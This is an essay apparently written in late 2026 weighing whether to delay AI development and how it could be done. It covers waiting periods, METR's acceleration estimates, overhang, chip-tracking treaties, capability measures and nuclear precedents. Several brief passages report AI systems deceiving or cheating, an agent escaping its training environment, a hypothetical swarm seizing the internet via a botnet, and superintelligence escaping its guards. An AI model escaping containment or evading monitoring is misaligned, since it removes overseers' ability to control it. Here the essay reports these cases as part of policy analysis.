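Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% without a delay. The table compares research that cuts the risk by a tenth each year with research that halves it.

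| Delay | Risk if research cuts it by 10% a year | Risk if research cuts it by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 19.7% | 17.8% |
| 5 months | 19.1% | 15.0% |
| 1 year | 18.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 years | 16.2% | 5.0% |

Carlsmith estimates that further delay is worthwhile as long as each year lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on whose interests count. In both columns of the table, the first year lowers the risk by more than that. Carlsmith thinks real research would easily do the same for some years, though maybe not for decades.

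### Safety, evaluation and restraint

Of Carlsmith's three factors, capability restraint supplies the time, which people can use to improve the other two, safety progress and risk evaluation. Each factor is of limited use without the others. A government that can halt development but can't tell how dangerous a system is won't know when to stop or restart, and recognizing the danger won't help a government that has no means of stopping. Carlsmith therefore particularly emphasizes "building the brakes", which means gaining the ability to slow down in case stronger evidence of danger appears.

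AI systems may soon do most of the safety research, much faster than people can. Carlsmith hopes so, because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, but he says it still matters how much time the AI systems have. The same systems speed up research on capabilities. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, each new level of capability arrives ten times sooner, and safety researchers get no more done at each level than before. To do more, they need either slower capability research or a larger share of the resources.

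Some of the work also can't go much faster. A test of how a model behaves over a month-long project takes about a month. People have to check what AI researchers report, at least until they have good reason to trust them. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that more capable models show problems that are harder to bring out in short tests, such as those that arise in swarms or over long tasks, so testing periods may have to get longer.

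How much time people want depends largely on who they expect to do the research. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even today's geniuses could solve alignment, and would use a halt to make human researchers more intelligent. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade, since somebody has to develop the biology, the enhanced people have to grow up or recover, and they then have to do the research at human speed. Copying human brains into software might be faster, but by one estimate he cites, fewer than 500 people work directly on it. He thinks trustworthy AI systems that can do the research will probably be available sooner. If he is right, a delay of a few years could achieve a lot, provided it still allows AI systems to do safety research.

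Shifting resources to safety research can partly substitute for extra time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Giving some of the customers' share to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one version of the model and from 25% to 14% in another, without delaying any new capability. Also cutting capability research improved on this by less than one percentage point, even under the best such rule Gan tested. That small gain seems to count against delay, but the model sets a deadline for every new capability, so it never tests a long delay. The results also depend on an assumed relationship between computing power and safety, and nobody knows the real one.

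### Bacteria and gold mines

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei says that slowing AI down made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents, and could not deceive, manipulate or cheat to any great extent. Studying alignment in them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

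The investigations after the 2026 incidents support him on this, since re-running an attack, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, would have taught researchers little about a chatbot from 2023. But his argument about 2023 applies only to technical research. Governments could have spent those years hiring inspectors, writing laws and talking to one another without needing a model that cheats to study. Amodei himself now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing.

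He also sees the matter as urgent because he worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. However, he does not put a number on "greatly reduce" or derive the year or two from any estimate of how fast safety research goes.

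The best outside evidence on the speed of AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the rate is 1.9 times the earlier one on Anthropic's version of a standard index of capabilities, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 from other reasonable analyses, and an estimate of 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

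METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Most of the public evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and messier work may be speeding up less.

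If progress has doubled in speed, safety researchers have half as long with each generation of models, and developers would have to halve the pace to restore the conditions of 2025. Evaluators also have less time. At the new rate, METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic covered about as much progress as five months did before. METR's assessment of Anthropic's mid-July models came almost four months later, on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models posed little catastrophic risk, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. A slowdown might therefore help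 evaluators even if safety research gained nothing from it, because they could finish assessing one model before the next one replaced it.

### How much delay a waiting period yields

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said the wait could grow over time and that Anthropic had also pushed back its next model.

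The AI Futures Project put these measures into its model of how AI speeds up AI research, and Lifland reports the median results for the full automation of AI research and for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence itself.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
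|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

In one model of AI progress, postponing a large training run by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the real delay would be slightly longer. The effect is small because researchers keep finding improvements in the meantime, and the postponed run can use them.

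The waits add so little time because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. As a made-up example, suppose newer models double a company's research speed every six months. A 60-day wait before using each new model would hold the company to about 80% of the speed it would otherwise reach, and a 14-day wait to about 95%. If research speed instead doubled every two months, the figures would be about 50% and 85%. The same wait slows research more when progress is faster. That suits the purpose of the wait, which Amodei compares to a control rod in a reactor, and helps explain why the later milestones move by more than the first.

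Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's present proposals would not gain the year or two he wants. In their results, each day of a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days, and each day of a 60-day wait by 2.1. If the return keeps shrinking, delaying superintelligence by a full year would take a wait of more than about six months. The AI Futures Project has considered a rule that only models trained at least nine months earlier may assist AI research. Lifland calls the 60 to 90 days a good first step and the 14 days "non-negligible". Häggström (2026) is much more critical in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared AI development to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the new proposal, he decided he should have written 85 km/h instead of 50.

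These figures come from a model with strong assumptions. Lifland's estimates assume that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous, since Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models. Outcomes also vary widely around the medians. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) notes that the model also assumes that computing power grows by about 180% a year regardless of AI progress, and that AI systems rapidly gain "research taste", the judgement to choose experiments that will pay off. ronbodkin's own version assumes that AI improves much more slowly at the hard-to-check task of judging whether good test results mean real progress. That one change delays the projected automation of nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029.

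The group has revised its own forecast by more than that. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, partly because its authors had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point. Since then, METR has found a large speed-up. The modelled delays are therefore not reliable to the week. The broad conclusion that a short wait applied only to new models cannot add years of delay is more reliable, because it depends mainly on last month's model being nearly as useful as this month's.

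### Pausing now or pausing later

If governments could impose a single pause of fixed length, Bostrom's advice to build quickly and then pause briefly would favour waiting until AI is close to human level, when safety research should go fastest. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof adds that nobody can tell in advance when the critical period will come, and that an early pause may freeze development when safety work achieves little.

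The case for pausing now is that a later pause may come too late. If AI is already speeding up its own development, the period when it is useful for safety research but not yet too dangerous to build could be short, and governments might miss it while they argued over whether it had begun. Lifland wants an early pause partly to show China that the United States is serious, and he thinks getting the risk very low will take many years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that his group called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Carlsmith mentions another reason to pause early, which is that AI may be making biological attacks easier more quickly than defences improve. Pausing at a higher level of capability would then mean waiting in a more dangerous world.

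An example with invented numbers compares pausing now with pausing once models are near-human. The risk starts at 30%, and there will be only one pause, lasting twelve months. Each month of the pause, research cuts the remaining risk by 2% if it uses present models and by 6% if it uses near-human ones. Pausing now leaves a risk of about 24%, and pausing later leaves about 14%, but if the later pause never happens, the risk stays at 30%. Waiting is therefore better as long as the chance of missing the later pause is below about 59%. That threshold is high enough to favour waiting, but it falls if present models are nearly as informative as later ones. If research with near-human models cut the risk by 4% a month instead of 6%, for example, the threshold would be about 44%. It also falls if building the near-human systems is itself dangerous.

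Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause after which the race resumes as before. He would prefer restraint at every stage, where developers must meet a standard before taking the next step and the standard is open to revision as evidence comes in. felipecalerof similarly proposes adjustable brakes, such as limits that rise at a chosen rate or taxes that governments can vary. Under either approach, governments would not have to guess the one right moment to pause. But adjustable brakes can also be released under pressure, and Lifland doubts that the science of risk assessment is good enough yet to keep decisions about particular models from becoming contested judgement calls.

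### What piles up in the meantime

A pause could make matters worse by creating an overhang, which is stored potential for progress to jump when the pause ends. While governments limit the size of training runs, factories may keep making chips and researchers may keep having ideas. When the limit ends, companies could use several years' worth of both at once.

Better algorithms may matter as much as more chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. If that continued through a two-year freeze on large training runs, each chip would do the work of eight by the end, or of between three and 28 given the interval. He expects this progress to slow during a pause, though, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments. *Forecasting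 AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also assumes that algorithmic progress depends on computing power for experiments. In its model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of task that AI can complete. But the model leaves out the possibility of AI improving its own software without more chips, which is what advocates of restraint fear most.

The main danger of a pause is that it could shorten the period when safety work matters most, rather than that it could fail to delay superintelligence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI would take 24 months to reach a critical range of capability and another 12 to pass through it. If development paused for a year now, developers might use the chips and ideas accumulated in the meantime to enter the range at month 30 and leave it at month 38. Superintelligence would arrive two months later,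 but researchers would have four fewer months to work with the most informative systems. felipecalerof warns that a pause can have this effect if it starts and ends before the critical period.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a jump can happen only if somebody suddenly reverses or evades the limits and progress can then catch up with where it would have been. Loosening the limits gradually avoids the first condition, and limiting chip production as well as training would weaken the second. In annawang's proposed waiting period, a developer files a digital fingerprint of each new model with an auditor and may keep training the model, but may otherwise use it only for safety testing until the wait ends. annawang chose not to delay training partly because a delay would let improvements in method pile up. Overhang is therefore a good argument against an abrupt pause with a fixed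 end date, but a much weaker one against a steady slowdown.

### Whether researchers would run out of things to study

Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that safety and capability advance together, so a pause would hurt alignment research by cutting it off from the newest models. In her view, researchers learn by trying methods on real systems and seeing what fails, and theorists made little practical progress before capable language models existed.

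Events since then have strengthened Belrose's premise but weakened her conclusion. Capable models have proved far more useful for research than theory alone, as Amodei now says, but researchers have more of them than they can examine. The investigators of the 2026 incidents would have gained more from extra time and access than from a newer model. Belrose is still right that some failures appear only in stronger systems and that a long freeze would leave them undiscovered. That is a good reason to move forward in steps rather than stay at one level for decades.

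Extra time might also prolong disagreement instead of settling it, and a pause that can end only when everyone agrees may never end. People have argued about superintelligence for decades without agreeing, and Irving expects the main disputes to still be unresolved when the chance to act on them has passed. New evidence doesn't always help. METR says that much of the redacted material at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

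But people have sometimes changed their minds quickly in response to evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times the old rate for the year. After looking at the data, the team reported about twice the old rate. Narrow, measurable questions like this are easier to settle than whether superintelligence will be good for humanity. This is an advantage of Carlsmith's staged approach, in which evaluators need to agree only on whether the next step is safe enough. He also warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety before lifting any restraint, because the world faces other dangers while it waits. Safety methods can also improve while people still disagree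 about how much they were needed.

### Pauses that last too long, or stop the money

wolajacy fears that a pause would become permanent because investment would dry up. Others expect restrictions to harden into permanent ones, as emergency rules sometimes do. Carlsmith agrees that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he does not think permanent restraint is even possible, because algorithms keep improving and somebody will eventually slip past the limits. Critics who say that no pause could hold have little reason to worry that one might last for ever.

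A collapse in investment is more plausible, since investors have paid for data centres expecting better models. Its severity would depend on the policy. Companies could keep selling existing models under either a waiting period or a complete halt, but a halt would also stop them developing new ones and remove much of the reason to build more data centres. A collapse would also shrink the overhang, because nobody would stockpile chips for a technology they no longer expected to profit from. So a critic cannot fully make both objections to the same pause, since progress may jump afterwards if investment holds up but will probably resume slowly if it collapses. Slow progress is a loss, but for someone who thinks the risk is 20% and falling with research, it is much smaller than the loss wolajacy describes.

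Carlsmith is more concerned about who would hold power during a long restraint. Within one country, a regulator can approve AI systems without building any, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft. Rival states have no neutral body that they would trust with their secrets, so an international regime might become a single shared project, or one country might enforce the rules with overwhelming military strength. Either could put dangerous power in few hands. Restraint could also make democracies lose their lead over authoritarian states, and a badly designed attempt might provoke a backlash without making anything safer. He still supports restraint, because he thinks an unrestrained race also concentrates power and extra time could help societies prepare for that too. But he accepts that the dangers of restraint could in some cases outweigh the gain in safety, even while misaligned AI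 remains a serious risk.

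## Whether development can be slowed or contained in practice

Premise 5 is that governments and companies can achieve delay or containment without unacceptable sacrifices. Most advocates of restraint hope to limit what anyone builds rather than rely on confining a finished superintelligence, because a system far cleverer than its guards could escape by finding one flaw they had missed. Limiting development requires some way of finding out what developers are doing.

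### Counting chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres that use a great deal of power. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, largely at one company, TSMC, and the Dutch company ASML makes almost all the machines that print the most advanced ones. Chips could therefore have the role in AI inspections that uranium has in nuclear ones. Because chips are physical objects, inspectors can count them as they leave the factory, follow them to a data centre and check what they are used for.

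Scher and colleagues build their draft treaty on this. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations performed by a computer) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. Further training of an existing model would be capped at 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the treaty would permit. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

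Under the treaty, nobody could keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them working at half that speed would take four years to reach the treaty's ceiling. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would take 23 days. Governments would therefore have to track down chips already in use as well as new ones, using sales records, electricity consumption, spies, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

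That would be a huge job, and one objection is that new chips will soon vastly outnumber the old ones anyway. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, since China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

Inspectors would also have to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or only running an old one. At first they would need continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips might do some of this checking, but these are at an early stage.

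None of this would stop a government that openly expelled the inspectors, because it would still have the chips and could start training at once. If the parties destroyed their chips and factories instead, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the AI they now use. Scher and colleagues propose keeping the chips and relying on sanctions, backed by any other means states have of disrupting a forbidden project.

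### How better methods undo the count

A chip count shows how much computing somebody can do, but not what they can achieve with it, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year, which is close to the halving every eight months that Carlsmith cites. At the threefold rate, one chip can do after three years what took 27 chips at the start.

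Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods, and somebody has hidden 1,000 H100s, which run at half speed. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would really take, but the pattern would be similar for other figures.

| Years after the limits begin | Time the hidden cluster would need | Number of chips that can do what 16 did at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 years | 16 |
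| 1 | 21 years | 5.3 |
| 2 | 7.1 years | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 0.6 |
| 4 | 9.5 months | 0.2 |
| 5 | 3.2 months | 0.07 |

The hidden cluster is nearly useless at first but a serious threat by the fourth year. As the last column shows, inspectors who wanted to keep their original margin of safety would have to track individual chips by the third year and eventually monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do that, and think it would be wrong to try.

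Scher and colleagues propose restricting the research itself. They admit this is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative, because capabilities could still grow through better methods if only chips were limited. If restrictions cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, then at the end of year five the hidden cluster in the example would still need more than eight years. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and allow medium-sized training runs to use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

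Sudden advances would be harder to handle than a steady trend. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 in one step, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might have no warning of another such advance. An entirely different approach to AI might need few chips, in which case counting chips would achieve very little.

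Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that their plan would probably work if governments adopted it soon. They warned that once AI could do a large part of AI research, governments would have to control what people did with existing models as well as limit training. METR has since attributed most of the speed-up at Anthropic to AI, so AI may be close to that threshold or already past it. The small number of human experts is also less reassuring if AI systems can replace them. Chip controls could still slow a large project considerably, but a scheme adopted now would have to be more intrusive than the one Scher and colleagues drafted.

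### From a ban to a speed limit

The draft treaty has no end date. Its restrictions would last until conditions changed, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the problems they set themselves, and experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, has named a year, 2040.

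Amodei's plan of September 2026 has three steps and would not stop training. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could examine the training process as well as the finished model. Some bank regulators already place supervisors inside banks in this way. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so governments would have to help. Third, democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian states to the extent that compliance could be verified, while the United States kept its export controls.

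Anthropic has begun the first step on its own. In November Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles. Three would mostly help outsiders see what was going on, by requiring companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The other two would restrain development directly, by setting speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and by pacing the frontier as a whole.

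OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that AI companies agree on how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their reason, that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond our control if it were vastly beyond our understanding. This argument goes further than many advocates of restraint do, since the case for restraint usually starts from the fear of misalignment.

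Altman and Brockman's scheme is much less definite about enforcement. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not name the first limit, who would check it or the penalty for ignoring it. Faisal adds that they gave governments no part in the scheme.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would check | When a limit would lift |
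|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, and research towards superintelligence | A joint technical body, with the United States and China also checking for themselves | When agreed safety conditions hold, perhaps after decades |
| Amodei | The rate at which companies improve frontier models | Evaluators inside each company, backed by law | Model by model, once there has been time to make each one safe |
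| Altman and Brockman | How far AI may exceed human abilities | Nobody named | When a company shows adequate safeguards |

### Finding a measure

Limiting a model's capability requires a way to measure it. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests, and calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". When a language model reads a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the one that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so better models have lower perplexity.

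OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this measure in an essay on 22 November, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures, called loss an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures. But loss reflects only pretraining, so it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the figures from Kaplan's reply in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also scores lower, at 137 against 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

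Kaplan also argued that a company could alter its training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the model. If governments or companies capped only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents. If Byrnes is right about where ruthlessness comes from, a cap on perplexity could push developers towards the kind of training that produces it.

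Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among reasoning models with public weights and the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold for them, particularly once the cap had left them with no other way to improve. A cap on perplexity would therefore slow AI progress without limiting how capable AI could eventually become.

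Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A company would find it harder to game all of these at once. But they are harder to measure, as METR found at Anthropic, and a company about to hit a limit would have a strong reason to dispute the result.

### What governments have done so far

In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI, and that July a White House plan described the country as racing for "global dominance" in the technology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts those directives with a more cautious U.S. approach since then.

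The main result of that caution is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't break into other people's systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outsider should check it again. A board committee should receive all the reports and see that problems get fixed.

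The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." It doesn't limit how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may improve one, so a signatory could comply fully and still develop more capable models as fast as possible. The accord is useful to advocates of restraint because a later law could use its auditors and board committees, and the signatories accepted that legislation might eventually make sense. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump is also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. The same report cites a poll from that month in which 55% of Americans said it would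 be good to slow AI development.

Diplomacy has produced less, and its results do not yet restrain anyone. Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. In November, as Faisal reports, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked other countries to commit to keeping AI under human control.

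A hotline is still a familiar first step. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. Scher and colleagues likewise suggest starting with openness and confidence-building, then adding restrictions as political support grows. They accept that their full treaty lacks that support today. But a gradual approach risks taking too long. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty came five years after the test ban, and chip controls weaken each year as algorithms improve.

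### Bombs, germs and clones

States have sometimes held back useful technologies, and people who think this is impossible have to explain those cases. The three most commonly cited precedents differ in how expensive the technology is, how visible it is and how much armies want it.

| Technology | Cost | Visibility | Military value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High | Large plants, scarce materials | Very high | Spread slowly, to nine states |
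| Biological weapons | Low | Easy to hide in ordinary laboratories | Doubtful | Widely renounced, but with massive cheating |
| Human reproductive cloning | Moderate | Small laboratories | None | No confirmed birth |
| Superintelligence | Very high, but falling | Large data centres, for now | Possibly decisive | Unknown |

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties, and there are nine nuclear states. Enriching uranium takes big, specialised plants, which inspectors can check. However, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined, left and built a bomb.

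The Non-Proliferation Treaty's record is fair for nuclear weapons, but a similar record might not be adequate for superintelligence, because Scher and colleagues think even one breakout would be too many. By that standard, the treaty failed within four years, when India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Their draft agreement imitates the treaty but is stricter. It would require parties to help prevent superintelligence everywhere, or at least not obstruct that effort, and would deny AI chips to states that did not join. Even an agreement that failed after fifteen years would have gained that time, which may be enough for someone who wants only to delay superintelligence.

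The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped launch it, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to make the weapons it banned. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because it already had nuclear weapons and saw little use for weapons that were slow and hard to aim. A ban without inspections seems to restrain mainly those who didn't much want the weapon.

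Human cloning is the most encouraging precedent for containing superintelligence, but also the least relevant. After scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries banned the cloning of people, and nobody has confirmed a birth. However, hardly anyone had a strong reason to clone a person. The world could also survive one person breaking a rule like this, which may not be true of superintelligence. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, a court in China sent him to prison and no industry followed.

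Scher and colleagues also cite the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which banned a weapon before it was in general use. The protocol is a weaker precedent than it appears, because it prohibits using and transferring such lasers but not developing them.

Developing superintelligence currently resembles developing nuclear weapons because it requires enormous facilities that others can detect. Each improvement in algorithms makes it a little more like developing biological weapons, which takes smaller facilities that are easier to hide. Superintelligence also has greater economic value than any of the technologies used as precedents, which gives countries more reason to pursue it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a milder form of this problem by promising its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. The draft AI treaty similarly allows existing models and specialised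 systems such as self-driving cars.

The case for agreement is in one respect stronger for superintelligence than it was for nuclear weapons. A state can control its nuclear weapons, so a state that feels threatened has reason to acquire them. If advocates of restraint are right about alignment, a superintelligence would endanger its makers as much as anyone else. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to hold back, whatever its rivals did.

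### If the careful stop and the careless go on

Companies that slow down may be overtaken by less careful ones, which is OpenAI's argument for shared rules. OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from the isolated environment where it was being trained. Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next models by at least six weeks. Companies can evidently slow down on their own, but so far they have done so only for short periods.

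Scher and colleagues largely agree with the objection and conclude that restraint must be worldwide. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together but did nothing about everyone else, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. Controls on chip sales would make that wait longer, so the two leading powers don't need every country to cooperate, as long as they and a few suppliers can keep the chips from anyone who refuses to join.

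Whether development can be slowed depends on the United States and China. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first, and Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead. They reply that racing is worse, since a superintelligence nobody can control is no use to the country that builds it, but this argument would persuade only a government that thinks the danger is real.

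A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on that belief. Suppose a government values a superintelligence under its own control at 1, one under its rival's control at 0.2, a lasting halt at 0.5 and a catastrophe at 0. It has an even chance of winning a race. If superintelligence has a probability *r* of ending in catastrophe whoever builds it, the race is worth 0.6 × (1 − *r*) to the government, which therefore prefers a halt if *r* is above about 17%.

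The government might still sign the agreement and cheat. Suppose cheating wins the race if inspectors don't notice, and the race resumes if they do. If *d* is the chance that they notice, cheating is worth (1 − *r*) × (1 − 0.4*d*), and the government complies only if that is less than 0.5.

| Risk of catastrophe the government believes in | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
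| 20% | 94% |
| 30% | 71% |
| 40% | 42% |
| 50% | None |

Persuasion and inspection can partly replace each other. A government that takes the danger very seriously needs little monitoring, while one that puts the risk at 20% needs almost perfect inspection, unless sanctions make cheating less attractive than assumed in the table. A government that puts the risk below 17% would rather race openly, so better inspection does not help. With these values, leaders who accepted the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers would not sign at all. Different values would move the thresholds, but Scher and colleagues identify the same political obstacle. They judged that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

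Amodei's approach requires less trust. The United States would keep its export controls, and so its lead, while it negotiated, and could use part of that lead to move more carefully. But China has little reason to slow down under an arrangement designed to keep it behind. Scher and colleagues would instead give both countries an equal veto, which is a better offer to China but would be much harder to get approved in Washington.

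### Who would hold the permits

Somebody has to decide which training runs may go ahead, and whoever does would have a great deal of power. Under the draft treaty, this would be an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China. The council would appoint the head of the technical body, set overall policy and approve inspections at short notice, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries might take part in debates by invitation. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

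Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse a system that gathers AI chips into known places and tracks researchers. They think the present course is more dangerous, because a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, which could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. States also have some experience with this kind of authority. The American government already inspects nuclear facilities, controls sensitive exports and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

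The comparison by Scher and colleagues is less one-sided than they suggest. They don't expect the first superintelligence to obey anyone, and ten people can rule through one only if it obeys them. Anyone who shares that expectation should give less weight to the danger of an all-powerful company, and anyone who rejects it has less reason to want the treaty.

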